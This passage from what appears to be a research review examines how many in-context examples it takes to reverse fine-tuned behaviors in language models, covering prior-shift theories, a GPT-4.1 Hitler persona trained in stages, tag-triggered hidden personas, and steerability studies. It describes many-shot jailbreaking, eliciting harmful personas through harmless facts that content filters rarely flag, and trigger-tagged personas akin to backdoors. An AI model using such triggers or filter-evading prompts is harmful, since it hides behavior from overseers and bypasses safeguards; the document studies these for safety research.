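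A high threshold after DPO therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may favor the trained source more strongly, or it may have become worse at recognizing the other sources, so that each example from them has less effect.

Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, reversed a trained behavior in an even smaller model, with about 1.2 million weights. They trained it to predict points on random polynomial curves from example points, then fine-tuned it to cap its predictions at a fixed level, as a toy version of refusal. When the prompt contained uncapped examples, the model began to exceed the cap, and more examples made this more likely. The experiment did not vary the amount of fine-tuning, so it shows that examples can undo the training but not whether more training would require more examples.

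### Other formulas fit about as well

The claim about the prior assumes that the Bayesian law describes the curves. Arora and colleagues compared it with three formulas that contain no prior. The first is a power law, C × n^(−α) + k, which describes how the model's error on the next example shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. They took it from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which found that the effect of many demonstrations of unwanted behavior follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. The second is a bounded version that replaces n with 1 + n/m, so the curve levels off at both ends. The third is a logistic curve, C / (1 + (n/m)^(−α)) + k, which is the dose-response formula from pharmacology in different symbols.

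The table gives the average error of each formula (lower is better). The first three columns are for the synthetic data before fine-tuning, and the last is for seven released models.

| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% | Predicted from the first 10% | Seven released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.168 |
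| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.160 |

The four formulas fit the whole curve almost equally well. The Bayesian law was clearly better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, which is the forecast a developer with short prompts would need. Given the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average and beat the Bayesian law for the three deepest models.

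A less restricted version of the Bayesian law, with about twice as many adjustable parameters, fitted the whole curves as well as any other model but extrapolated worst, with an error of 0.182. Much of what the law adds to a plain curve lies in quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the probability of one source's examples under another source. Many combinations of these quantities can produce nearly the same curve.

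The released models were instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Arora and colleagues tested them on six sets of questions covering common sense, logic, three personas and harmful requests. The logistic curve had the lowest average error, with a small but statistically significant advantage over the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law did not differ significantly from the other two formulas. A logistic curve has a midpoint and a slope but no prior, so a researcher could describe the data equally well without one. Arora and colleagues accept this, and say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners.

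The law also assumes that the model chooses among a fixed list of sources. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) calls such a model a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers the tasks seen in training, and contrasts it with a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole range from which those tasks came. A generalizing predictor can pick up a task it has never seen. If the opposing behavior is such a task, the prior fitted for it has no obvious counterpart in the model's training.

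### One released model before and after instruction tuning

To see whether the pattern holds outside synthetic data, Arora and colleagues compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only its main training, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to act as an assistant. The comparison includes no measured amounts of training in between. They asked persona questions like those Bigelow and colleagues used, covering Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

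The Instruct version had a lower prior for all three personas, but with enough examples the posterior (the probability of the persona after the model reads the examples) still rose to saturation. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggest that instruction tuning may involve too little computation, compared with the main training, to do more.

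Some of this follows from the formula, in which evidence grows linearly. For any finite prior, the posterior must therefore saturate eventually if the examples favor the persona at all. The formula alone does not guarantee that the persona's answers would become common within the prompt lengths tested, up to about 7,000 tokens, as they did.

The other fitted numbers do not support the conclusion as stated. The efficiency K was 2.4 times lower in the Instruct version for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and 4.2 times lower for narcissism. The per-example probabilities were between 0.53 and 0.63 in the Base version and between 0.98 and 1.00 in the Instruct version. With a long enough prompt, the Instruct version gave the persona's answers to the yes/no questions almost every time, while the Base version did so only slightly more often than chance.

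The Instruct version can have a lower K and still learn faster from examples, because the evidence rate also depends on P⁺ and P⁻. Each question has two answers, so a rough calculation can assume that the opposite character gives the persona's answer with whatever probability remains after its own. Under that assumption, the evidence rate for Machiavellianism is about 0.07 per example in the Base version and 0.32 in the Instruct version. For all three personas, each example counts at least three times as much after instruction tuning, even though K fell. This is an illustration, not a fitted result, but it agrees with Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that alignment training makes unwanted behavior both rarer and easier to evoke with each further piece of evidence.

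The efficiency estimates can also be unstable. On the logic questions, K was 46 times higher in the Instruct version. All four formulas fitted that model's logic curve with exactly the same error, as happens when a curve is nearly flat. Such a curve contains almost no information about how fast a model learns, so K can take nearly any value.

### Does training move only the starting point?

Later research gives some support to the idea that training shifts the prior and nothing else, and several reasons to doubt it.

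In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested language models on flips of biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' theorem predicts, and their deviations came mainly from badly calibrated priors. That fits the view that models differ mostly in their starting points. But coin flips are a neutral subject, and a behavior that developers have deliberately trained into or out of a model might not follow the same rule.

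Evidence that instruction tuning makes models harder to redirect with examples is ambiguous. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned ones still used demonstrations to show general abilities, but struggled on tasks that required adapting heavily to the context. It suggests very strong priors as one possible cause. Excessive training on tasks with a single right answer, or overfitting to particular benchmarks, could also explain the result, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

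In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end or the other of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and saved checkpoints along the way. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a dimension. They tested each checkpoint on questions left out of training, once asked plainly and once with an explicit instruction to answer from a stated point of view.

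Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all plain questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. Their ability to follow an instruction to take the other side kept declining as training continued. In RLHF and DPO runs, it also declined when the researchers weakened the penalty for departing from the original model. The test with contrary context therefore still showed differences between checkpoints after the plain test no longer did. This is the strongest evidence so far that resistance to context can reflect differences in the amount of training that ordinary tests miss. But the test used a single instruction and did not vary the amount of context, so it gives no threshold, and Dierking and colleagues caution that their measures of training pressure only rank the settings within one setup.

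The models also became worse at identifying which of the two answers expressed a given point of view. Dierking and colleagues tested this because a stronger prior alone could explain why the instructions stopped working. If only the prior had changed, a model trained toward individualism should still be able to say which answer is the collectivist one. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the matching answer.

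This result could also come from a habit of picking the trained answer. All the training used multiple-choice questions, and a strong enough habit would carry over to the identification questions, whatever the model knew. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training. Fine-tuning on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions, while the model's default choices mostly stayed the same. The knowledge may therefore have been hard to reach rather than gone. Either way, the number of examples needed to reverse these models would measure more than the prior.

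The effect of a given number of training steps on a model's use of examples also depends on the training method and on how far the examples are from the training data. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models for 1,000 to 10,000 steps to predict one family of smooth functions from example points. On new test functions, the models' errors fell at every number of examples, so the whole learning curve moved. On much rougher functions, supervised fine-tuning tended to make predictions worse than the original model's, while a reinforcement learning method improved them.

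Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) add in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that it also depends on which weights the training updates. They mathematically analyzed one simplified layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input. The model had to predict a number from d inputs using hidden coefficients, which it could infer from examples in the prompt. They then worked out what happens when fine-tuning teaches the model one set of coefficients so well that it needs no examples.

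If fine-tuning updates all the attention weights, the model performs the task it was fine-tuned for as well as possible with no examples in its context. But when it reads unlimited examples of either that task or its exact opposite, in which every coefficient has the reverse sign, its error is as large as if it always answered zero. No number of examples produces the opposite behavior, so the model has no reversal threshold.

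If the training updates only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes forward, the avoidable error on the opposite task with unlimited examples shrinks to 1/(d + 4)² of that amount. With d = 20 inputs, this is 1/576, so the examples reverse the behavior almost completely. However, the model does slightly worse on the trained task without examples, where one twelfth of the avoidable error remains.

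Real language models have many layers and a more complicated form of attention, and Lee and colleagues claim only that their experiments agree qualitatively with the theory. Even so, two developers could fine-tune copies of one model on the same data until both passed every ordinary test, and examples in the prompt might reverse the trained behavior in one copy but never in the other, because one developer updated all the weights and the other only some.

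## A persona trained in stages and then countered with examples

Arora and colleagues and Lee and colleagues got fairly clear answers about what fine-tuning changes because their models were small or simplified. In the closest experiment on a commercial model, described in a February 2026 LessWrong post, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 until it answered as Adolf Hitler. At successive stages of training, they filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers to see how much of its earlier behavior returned. Kim and colleagues have since tested personas of more figures on more models, but they created those personas by prompt alone, so the numbers on reversing a fine-tuned persona come from the post.

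### Ninety harmless facts

The training data consisted of 90 questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favorite music and daily habits. None of it was hateful, and no single answer identified the speaker. Other researchers had already found that fine-tuning on facts like these can change how a model answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they call weird generalization. GPT-4.1 took on the whole character, though it could have just memorized the answers.

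Berczi and colleagues measured the persona in two ways. For identity, they asked the model its full name, its birth year, the town where it was born, and its mother's and father's names, and counted the answers that matched Hitler. For alignment, they asked five questions unrelated to the biography, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored those answers from 0 to 100. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, giving 100 answers per measure for each number of examples in the prompt.

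The counter-examples used the same question-and-answer format with an assistant's answers. In one, the assistant is asked whether it wears glasses and replies that it doesn't, because it is an AI with no physical form.

The experiment rests on the idea from Bigelow and colleagues that different influences on a model add up in log-odds. An early version of the post by Berczi and colleagues gives fine-tuning its own term in the sum:

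log-odds of the persona = prior log-odds + shift from fine-tuning + shift from examples

If this is right, further fine-tuning pushes the persona's log-odds up, and it takes more counter-examples to bring them back down.

### What the counter-examples recovered

After two epochs of training, GPT-4.1 answered as Hitler on 71% of the identity questions, and the counter-examples recovered 68% of the alignment score it had lost. After five epochs, it answered as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counter-examples recovered only 14%. For example, if training had lowered the score from 90 to 50 in both cases, the counter-examples would have raised it to about 77 after two epochs and about 56 after five.

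The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence covers only two epochs of one persona in one model. The percentages also show the effect of a given number of counter-examples, not how many it takes to reverse the persona. The counter-examples confirmed a difference that the ordinary test had already shown, with scores of 71% and 99%. A harder test would compare two later stages that both score 99% on the ordinary test, so that only the counter-examples could reveal a difference.

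Berczi and colleagues suggest that after enough training the prior becomes so concentrated that examples no longer shift it. Their figures don't require this. Suppose that the alignment loss is proportional to the identity rate and that the model read the same number of counter-examples at both stages. Recovering 68% of the loss would then mean that identity fell by 68% too, from 71% to about 23%. The same steps for both stages give:

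| | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity before counter-examples (measured) | 71% | 99% |
| Lost alignment recovered (measured) | 68% | 14% |
| Identity after counter-examples (implied) | 23% | 85% |
| Log-odds of the persona, before and after | 0.9 and −1.2 | 4.6 and 1.7 |
| Shift caused by the counter-examples | 2.1 | 2.9 |

On this rough calculation, the counter-examples moved the log-odds at least as far after five epochs as after two. The recovery shrank because a model at 99% needs a large drop in log-odds before its answers visibly change. But the shift after five epochs is very uncertain. If 99 answers out of 100 match, the true rate could be anywhere from about 95% to 99.8%, which puts the shift between 1.4 and 4.5. The effect of the counter-examples could therefore have fallen by a third or doubled by the fifth epoch. This leaves open the most important question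 for the theory, which is whether further fine-tuning moves only the starting point or also weakens the effect of examples.

The same log-odds also suggest how far apart the two thresholds might be. If every counter-example counts equally, GPT-4.1 would need about five times as many after five epochs as after two. If the evidence grows only as the square root of their number, it would need about 26 times as many. Berczi and colleagues list a joint fit of fine-tuning and examples among their next steps, which could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

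The calculation also assumes that identity and alignment change proportionally, which may not be true in GPT-4.1. When the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 biographical facts in the prompt, it answered as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. A model can thus still identify as a persona without expressing most of its views, and a recovery figure based on alignment might not reflect this. With a harmless persona, there may be no alignment loss to recover. Kim and colleagues found that models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, so an experiment that countered a trained Marie Curie persona would have to measure identity instead.

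### Four to eight counter-examples made it worse

In the models trained for one or two epochs, the first few counter-examples strengthened the persona. The share of answers given as Hitler was higher with four or eight assistant answers in the prompt than with none, and it fell only when the prompt contained more than eight.

Berczi and colleagues think the format of the counter-examples initially strengthened the persona. The persona was trained on short personal questions with short answers, and the counter-examples have the same format. The model may at first respond to this format as it was trained to, until enough answers accumulate for their content to outweigh it. This is plausible, but the post reports no test that separates format from content. One such test would replace the assistant answers with neutral facts in the same format, a control that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe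 What They Say?* used for personas created in the prompt. If neutral facts also strengthened the persona, the format would be the likely cause.

The equation for the reversal threshold cannot produce this rise, because it lets assistant answers move the log-odds in only one direction. It would need another term to describe these models, one for the effect of the format, which could be large at first and fade as the content builds up. Without that term, a researcher who fitted the equation to short prompts would conclude that assistant answers strengthen the persona and that no number of them could reverse it.

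The rise might also occur in the later models without being visible. A model that already answers as Hitler 99% of the time can barely do so more often, so its identity rate can't show whether the first counter-examples raised its log-odds.

### Tags that decide which examples count

Berczi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to show the persona only on cue. They placed start and end markers around the biographical material and trained the model on it together with the model's own answers. The model was then supposed to answer as Hitler when a question appeared between the markers, and as the usual assistant otherwise.

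With no counter-examples, this model answered tagged questions as Hitler 60% of the time. Counter-examples with the same tags cut that rate to 0%, while untagged ones raised it to 72%.

The researchers conclude that the model keeps separate estimates of who is speaking for tagged and untagged text, and that an example updates only the estimate for its own format. This explains why the untagged examples failed. It does not obviously explain why identity rose above 60%, since untagged examples should then have left the answers to tagged questions unchanged. Berczi and colleagues suggest that untagged assistant answers strengthen the contrast between the two formats, which strengthens the relative evidence for the persona when the tags appear.

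The rise may also be due to chance. If each figure rests on 100 answers, as elsewhere in the study, a gap of 12 points or more would appear in about one in fourteen comparisons even if the untagged examples had no effect. The evidence is weaker because the answers come from only five questions. The drop from 60% to 0% is far too large to be chance. The safest reading is that only the tagged counter-examples removed the persona.

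The tag result is a serious problem for the idea that a behavior has one reversal threshold. This model has a threshold for tagged counter-examples, and a fairly low one if a modest number brought identity to zero, but it may have none for untagged counter-examples. A developer who didn't know about the tags would test the model with ordinary questions, see an ordinary assistant, and have nothing to reverse. One who knew about the persona but not the role of the tags could fill the prompt with untagged assistant answers and conclude that the persona was almost impossible to reverse.

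A prompt can create the same kind of switch without fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of tagged biographical facts and untagged assistant answers in one prompt. Tagged questions brought out the Hitler persona nearly 100% of the time, while untagged questions got answers closer to the assistant's. When they tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed. In both arrangements, the tagged material changed the model's behavior after fewer examples than the untagged material did. If tagged examples count for more than untagged ones, the evidence rate depends on formatting as well as content.

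Research on other trained behaviors suggests why some appear only with such a switch while others spread beyond it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* compares 120 fine-tuned models, each trained to show one behavior under one system prompt. The further the character evoked by that prompt was from the model's default character, the more closely the behavior stayed tied to the prompt (correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). These experiments used system prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about the tags.

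The same paper shows that a prompt can fail to fully reverse a behavior trained into the default character. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, then added a prompt that told it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, compared with 0% under the same prompt before fine-tuning.

### Creating the persona with examples alone

Berczi and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, putting the biographical facts into the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned on them. Llama 3.3 70B began answering as Hitler more than half the time at about six facts, and did so almost every time by 15. Qwen3 Next 80B's results fell between those of Llama and GPT-OSS 120B.

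The change also affected questions that the facts didn't cover. In one place, the researchers report that Llama's score on the five alignment questions fell from about 92 to about 53. In another, they report that it reached 20 to 30 at 32 facts, so the lower figure probably applies to the longest prompts. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, including many on science, daily life and AI, where the score fell from about 91 to about 74.

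GPT-4.1 seemed to hold this persona more firmly than Llama, though mainly in its views. Its identity curve resembled Llama's and leveled off near 90%. GPT-4.1 was much less firm than Llama when given facts about the Terminator, who is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the second, set in 1995. When the prompt pointed to 1984, GPT-4.1 gave the killer's answers about 44% of the time after a single example and 70% to 79% of the time after more. Llama reached about 30% after 32 examples. When the prompt pointed to 1995, both models gave the killer's answers 2% to 8% of the time. Which model ranks as firmer would therefore depend on the persona chosen.

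The choice of persona matters within one model too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested Llama 3.3 70B on fifteen historical personas (ten real people and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist), using facts of the same kind. On average, the model took on the persona's identity in 10% of answers after six facts and 25% after ten. The identity questions and the judge also differed from those in the earlier study, so the results are not strictly comparable. But a developer measuring how firmly Llama holds its assistant character would get about six facts with Hitler and more than twenty with the average of these fifteen personas.

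Putting up to 90 facts about cities, dishes or bird names in the prompt created no persona, even though fine-tuning on all three sets changed models in earlier research. For instance, fine-tuning on archaic bird names can make a model answer like someone living in the 1800s. If fine-tuning and prompting simply added to the same log-odds, enough bird names in the prompt should eventually have the same effect. Either 90 was too few, or fine-tuning can instill things that examples in a prompt cannot.

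Berczi and colleagues nevertheless propose that, as a safety measure, developers test how many harmless examples it takes to bring out a harmful persona before they release a model. This would be useful because such prompts are hard to catch. Kim and colleagues report that content filters flagged 3% of inputs when the prompt used accumulated facts, against 24% to 33% when it used a direct instruction with the same aim. A low count would be a useful warning, but a high count would reassure a developer only about the persona tested.

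### Is the model only playing along?

The main objection is that prompted personas are role-play. The reader who repeated part of the experiment with 15 facts got another reply in which Llama described the views that "the individual in question" probably held on gender roles, then gave a neutral historical answer. The reader suspected that the personas came from an implied instruction to role-play, rather than from a change in which character the model took itself to be.

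The reader's test put all the questions and answers into a single user message, which looks like a document about somebody. Kim and colleagues present the facts as turns in an ordinary conversation, so the model appears to have given the answers itself. This difference may matter, but Berczi and colleagues do not base their reply on it. They say they saw the same thing, and that a model which recognizes the user's intent then tries to infer the character from the answers. Their initial findings include replies in which the model is aware of imitating someone, in either the first or the third person, and replies with no sign of awareness.

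They concede only part of the objection. They argue that many models still behave as the character does, however the models interpret the request, and that early experiments suggest fine-tuned personas are less of an act than prompted ones. They borrow the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a character a model plays and one it has "realized," and admit that they can't say exactly where one ends and the other begins.

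Later work gives mixed support to the claim about fine-tuning. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) scored how firmly GPT-4.1 held the character of Voldemort on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model claims to be him, admits to role-playing, and drops the act when asked. The model scored 0.48 with 32 facts in the prompt, 0.59 after fine-tuning when the persona depended on tags, and 0.72 after fine-tuning when it did not. The researchers class the personas made by facts alone as surface role-play, because the model readily gives the character's name but goes back to answering as an AI when asked to step out of the role.

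That order fits the concession. But the system prompt openly asks for role-play and still scored 0.99, so a high score can't show that a persona is more than an act. The measurement also depends on how the question is asked. Models with a tag-dependent persona admitted to playing a character 95% of the time when the question was leading and 45% when it was open.

Fine-tuned personas can also be shallow in ways that an identity test misses. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 300 answers in the voice of each historical figure and took on the figure's identity 98% of the time. The researchers then had it assert a belief the figure would have held that is now known to be false, and mildly challenged it by asking whether it was sure, since many experts disagree. It stood by the claim only 14% of the time, often while still speaking in character.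 A more elaborate character-training method raised this to 62%.

Role-play would explain why models take on famous figures after a few facts but never take on obscure ones, and perhaps why GPT-4.1 needed only one clue for the Terminator. The number of facts needed would then depend only slightly on how firmly training fixes the assistant persona.

The objection also applies to the counter-examples, though less strongly. A prompt full of assistant answers also shows the model which role the user wants it to play, so after two epochs the model may have only been playing the assistant, with its trained persona unchanged. After five epochs, the same kind of prompt mostly failed to bring the assistant back. Whether or not the earlier recovery was role-play, three more epochs of training made the model much harder to move out of its persona with examples, and role-play alone doesn't explain why.

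## Counting demonstrations in released models

Berczi and colleagues trained the Hitler persona into GPT-4.1 themselves, so they knew how much training had produced it. Outsiders rarely know this about the behaviors a model has at release. Several studies have still varied the examples or statements in the prompts of released models, and their results can rank models, or traits within one model, by how much context it takes to change them. A ranking alone can't show how that resistance depends on training, because the researchers have no copy of the model with a known, smaller amount of training for comparison.

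### A budget of steering statements

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a list of statements in the prompt moves a model's personality. The statements came from a public Anthropic dataset, which has statements for and against each of 133 traits. The paper kept 32 traits with enough reliably labeled statements. The traits include agreeableness, risk-seeking and the view that the ends justify the means.

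Miehling and colleagues tell the model in the system prompt that it abides by certain principles, then list k statements drawn at random from one side of a trait. They call k the steering budget. They then ask the model whether it would make other statements about the same trait, and record whether "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability. Bigelow and colleagues asked similar yes/no questions, but first showed the model questions already answered in character. The statements Miehling and colleagues use are closer to a list of instructions.

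The effect of k statements is a steerability index:

index = (distance from the extreme before steering − distance from the extreme after steering) / distance between the two extremes

The extremes are the profiles of a model that always answers in favor of the trait and a model that always answers against it. Each profile is a distribution over the rate at which the model shows the trait, since a limited number of questions can't determine that rate exactly. The distance between profiles is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In practice the index is close to the change in the rate, so a model that gives agreeable answers 60% of the time before steering and 90% afterwards has an index of about 0.3.

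Subtracting the starting distance corrects for the baseline, so a model that was already agreeable doesn't count as highly steerable. But the index divides by the full range instead of by how far the model could still move. Without steering, Llama 3 8B gave the agreeable answer about 98% of the time, so no prompt could produce an index much above 0.01 in that direction. In contrast, a prompt for disagreeableness could move the model by nearly the full range.

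This affects one of the main findings, that models are easier to push away from a trait than toward it. On average, a single statement moved Llama 3 8B by 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. The model's baselines across the 32 traits average about 0.75, which leaves roughly 0.25 of room toward a trait and 0.75 away from it. One statement used up about nine-tenths of the room toward the trait and three-quarters of the room away from it, which reverses the asymmetry. Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, which has a similar average baseline, shifted by 0.10 and 0.31, or about 40% of the room in each direction. These shares are rough because the published shifts are averages over four groups of traits, while the baselines are averages over all 32.

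The differences between models are too large for the choice of denominator to explain. One statement moved IBM's Granite 7B by only 0.05 toward a trait and 0.16 away from it. For Granite 13B, the shifts were 0.12 and 0.15. More statements generally moved a model further, though the curves for Phi-3 medium sometimes turned back down. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a defense against long prompts filled with unwanted demonstrations may also make a model resist a long list of principles.

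Curves for the more advanced models tended to rise higher and flatten sooner. Miehling and colleagues think such models probably infer the request from fewer statements, so later ones are redundant. A conversation with Llama 3 8B fits this explanation. When the model was asked without steering whether it often starts arguments, it replied that it was a digital AI assistant and didn't argue with people. With one principle about ignoring other people's needs in its prompt, it answered that it loved to stir the pot.

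More capable models have lower thresholds in these curves. If Miehling and colleagues are right about the cause, these models understand the demonstrations more quickly, so their lower thresholds don't show that they hold their dispositions more weakly. In the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, a model that understands quickly has a high γ, which lowers the threshold whatever the prior log-odds are.

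Training in other behaviors can also lower the threshold. Developers train models to obey system prompts, including any principles listed there. If a developer trains a new version harder on both politeness and following system prompts, it might turn rude after fewer statements than the old one, despite its extra politeness training. The error can also go the other way. Miehling and colleagues cite 2024 research by Singh and colleagues, which found that the ability to learn from context can appear during training and later fade as a model comes to rely on its weights. In such a model the threshold would rise for every behavior, including those the later training never touched.

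### Slow learners and firm believers

To tell a firm disposition from slow learning, a researcher also needs to measure how much a model learns from its examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, from October 2026, provides several such measurements. It tests models that take both images and text, using pictures that contradict what the models learned in training. When shown a peacock with three legs, these models often answer that it has two. The demonstrations are other pictures with correct answers, such as a dog with five legs, and they give the model evidence that it should count what it sees.

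The pictures cover five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its color, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object stands relative to another. Each task has ordinary pictures and pictures that show an unexpected version. If demonstrations only taught the answer format, accuracy should improve on both kinds. In the Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion weights, sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy on the unexpected pictures from 61% to 76%, while accuracy on the ordinary ones fell from 87% to 85%. The version with 235 billion weights gained 27.2 percentage points on the unexpected pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones.

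Smaller versions of the same model gained much less. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unexpected pictures, in percentage points, from no demonstrations to sixteen.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Color | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
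| Spatial relation | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

A test with scrambled labels suggests that the small models seem to hold their expectations most firmly in these figures because they make little use of the demonstrations. The researchers gave the models 32 demonstrations whose answers didn't match the pictures, using simple images of abstract shapes so that there was no expectation to overcome. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5% in the 235B model, but only from 63.7% to 63.4% in the 2B model, the smallest. The 2B model kept its answers because it hardly used the content of the examples, and a model unaffected by wrong examples may well be unaffected by right ones too. An experimenter could keep adding demonstrations without ever reversing its behavior, and wrongly conclude that this behavior was the most strongly trained.

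Two models of similar size show the opposite case, where the thresholds differ mainly because the models started at different accuracies. On the unexpected leg counts, Qwen3-VL 32B answered about 4% correctly with no demonstrations and 36% with sixteen, while Google's Gemma-4 31B went from 21% to 70%. Only Gemma passed 50% within sixteen demonstrations. The demonstrations raised the log-odds of a correct answer by a similar amount in both models, about 2.5 for Qwen3-VL and 2.2 for Gemma, so Qwen3-VL has the higher threshold because it started lower. Its low start may still reflect both a strong expectation about how many legs animals have and a weak ability to count.

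Another test deliberately shifted the starting point by putting a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question. Without demonstrations, this lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on all the leg pictures from 33.0% to 28.9%. Sixteen demonstrations then raised accuracy by 22.1 points, compared with 20.7 points without the sentence. In log-odds, these gains are about 0.94 and 0.86, close to the equal gains the additive theory predicts when the prior changes and the evidence stays the same. This check is crude because it covers one task in one model and the percentages mix ordinary and unexpected pictures.

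A behavior may also resist reversal because the model can't do the alternative. On 450 images of eight to sixteen simple shapes, where no expectation about animals could interfere, demonstrations raised accuracy on some counts and lowered it on others, such as 10 and 15. The paper concludes that examples can bring out an ability that a learned expectation suppresses, but can't reliably strengthen a weak one. There is evidence that the expectation does cause errors in counting legs. When the researchers blocked the parts of the image that the model's internal activity linked to the animal's identity, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 32.1% to 46.3% without any demonstrations. Blocking the same number of random parts instead lowered it to 28.2%.

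Adding many demonstrations can lower accuracy without reversing the trained behavior. Qwen3.5 4B counted plain circles correctly 95% of the time with no demonstrations and 23% of the time with sixteen. One possible cause, according to the paper, is that sixteen or more picture demonstrations can make a prompt longer than 100,000 tokens. Counting changed answers would record this drop as a reversal, although the model more likely failed to process the long prompt correctly.

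### Errors that a definition does not fix

When a model's behavior depends on its own understanding of a concept, a developer might try to override that understanding with a definition. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested this on toxicity labeling, using five collections of online messages from sources such as gaming chats and news comments, each with a different definition of toxicity. Nine models labeled 1,000 messages from each collection, first given only the name of the task, then given the collection's definition, four labeled examples, or both.

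Richer prompts corrected 34.8% of initial errors overall, a share the study calls the rescue rate. Software that chose the examples automatically did no better on average than the plain prompts. The number of examples stayed at four, so the study shows the effect of four examples but not how many it takes to correct an error.

The 34.8% rescue rate overstates the benefit of adding a definition. Each message has only two possible labels, so a model that changed its answers at random would correct errors and spoil right answers at the same rate. Average accuracy was 80.3% with no definition and 82.0% with one. If the definition corrected errors at the overall rate, accuracy should have risen by almost seven points. It rose by less than two, which implies that about five points' worth of right answers turned wrong. Mistral Small (24 billion weights), the most easily steered model, corrected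 73.7% of its errors under one definition borrowed from a different collection, but it also spoiled 21.0% of its correct answers.

The models had also stated their confidence in each first answer, which roughly indicates where they started. A richer prompt corrected 51.8% of the wrong answers given with 60% to 70% confidence, but 20.8% of those given with more than 90% confidence. Both groups of answers came from the same models and prompts, so a general difference in learning speed can't explain the gap. The theory predicts this pattern if stated confidence tracks prior log-odds, but the result doesn't show whether more training produced the higher confidence. Some of the confident "errors" may also be reasonable readings of messages whose human labels were doubtful.

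At very low confidence, the rescue rate fell again. The messages in this range were mostly fragments such as "noob" or "wtf", with a median length of six words. Whether they are toxic depends on a conversation the model was not given, and adding examples of other messages would not supply it.

A separate experiment added context over three turns, giving four examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. The rescue rate rose from 7.5% after the first turn to 18.7% after the third, but reached only 8.5% for high-confidence errors. Each turn added a different kind of material, so we can't infer from the rise what further turns of the same kind would do.

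The models did respond to definitions. When the definition required attacks on a protected group, they labeled messages as toxic at a rate 7 to 12 points below the true one. When it covered any disruptive behavior, the rate was 9 to 13 points too high. Their stated confidence stayed between 84% and 91% throughout. So a prompt can shift a model's threshold for toxicity across thousands of messages without correcting most of its individual mistakes. Measuring the flip rate for single answers and measuring the change in the overall rate can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how firmly a model holds its own idea of toxicity.

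Model size did not predict how easily examples changed a model's answers. Mistral Small corrected more of its errors than Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost three times as large. Among the vision-language models, however, larger versions learned more from examples, so a researcher can't use the number of weights to adjust for learning speed.

### Why a count is not yet a dose

All of these comparisons assume that eight examples have as much influence in one prompt as in another. *In-Context Fixation* gives the clearest reason to doubt this, since one corrective example reversed the effect of seven opposing ones only when it came last. In the paper's main task, a model reads short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", each followed by the label "dog" or "cat", and then labels a new description.

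The order of the demonstrations can also have an effect when their counts are balanced. In Pythia models with at least a billion weights, accuracy was 72 to 81 points lower when four "cat" labels and four "dog" labels strictly alternated than when the same labels were shuffled.

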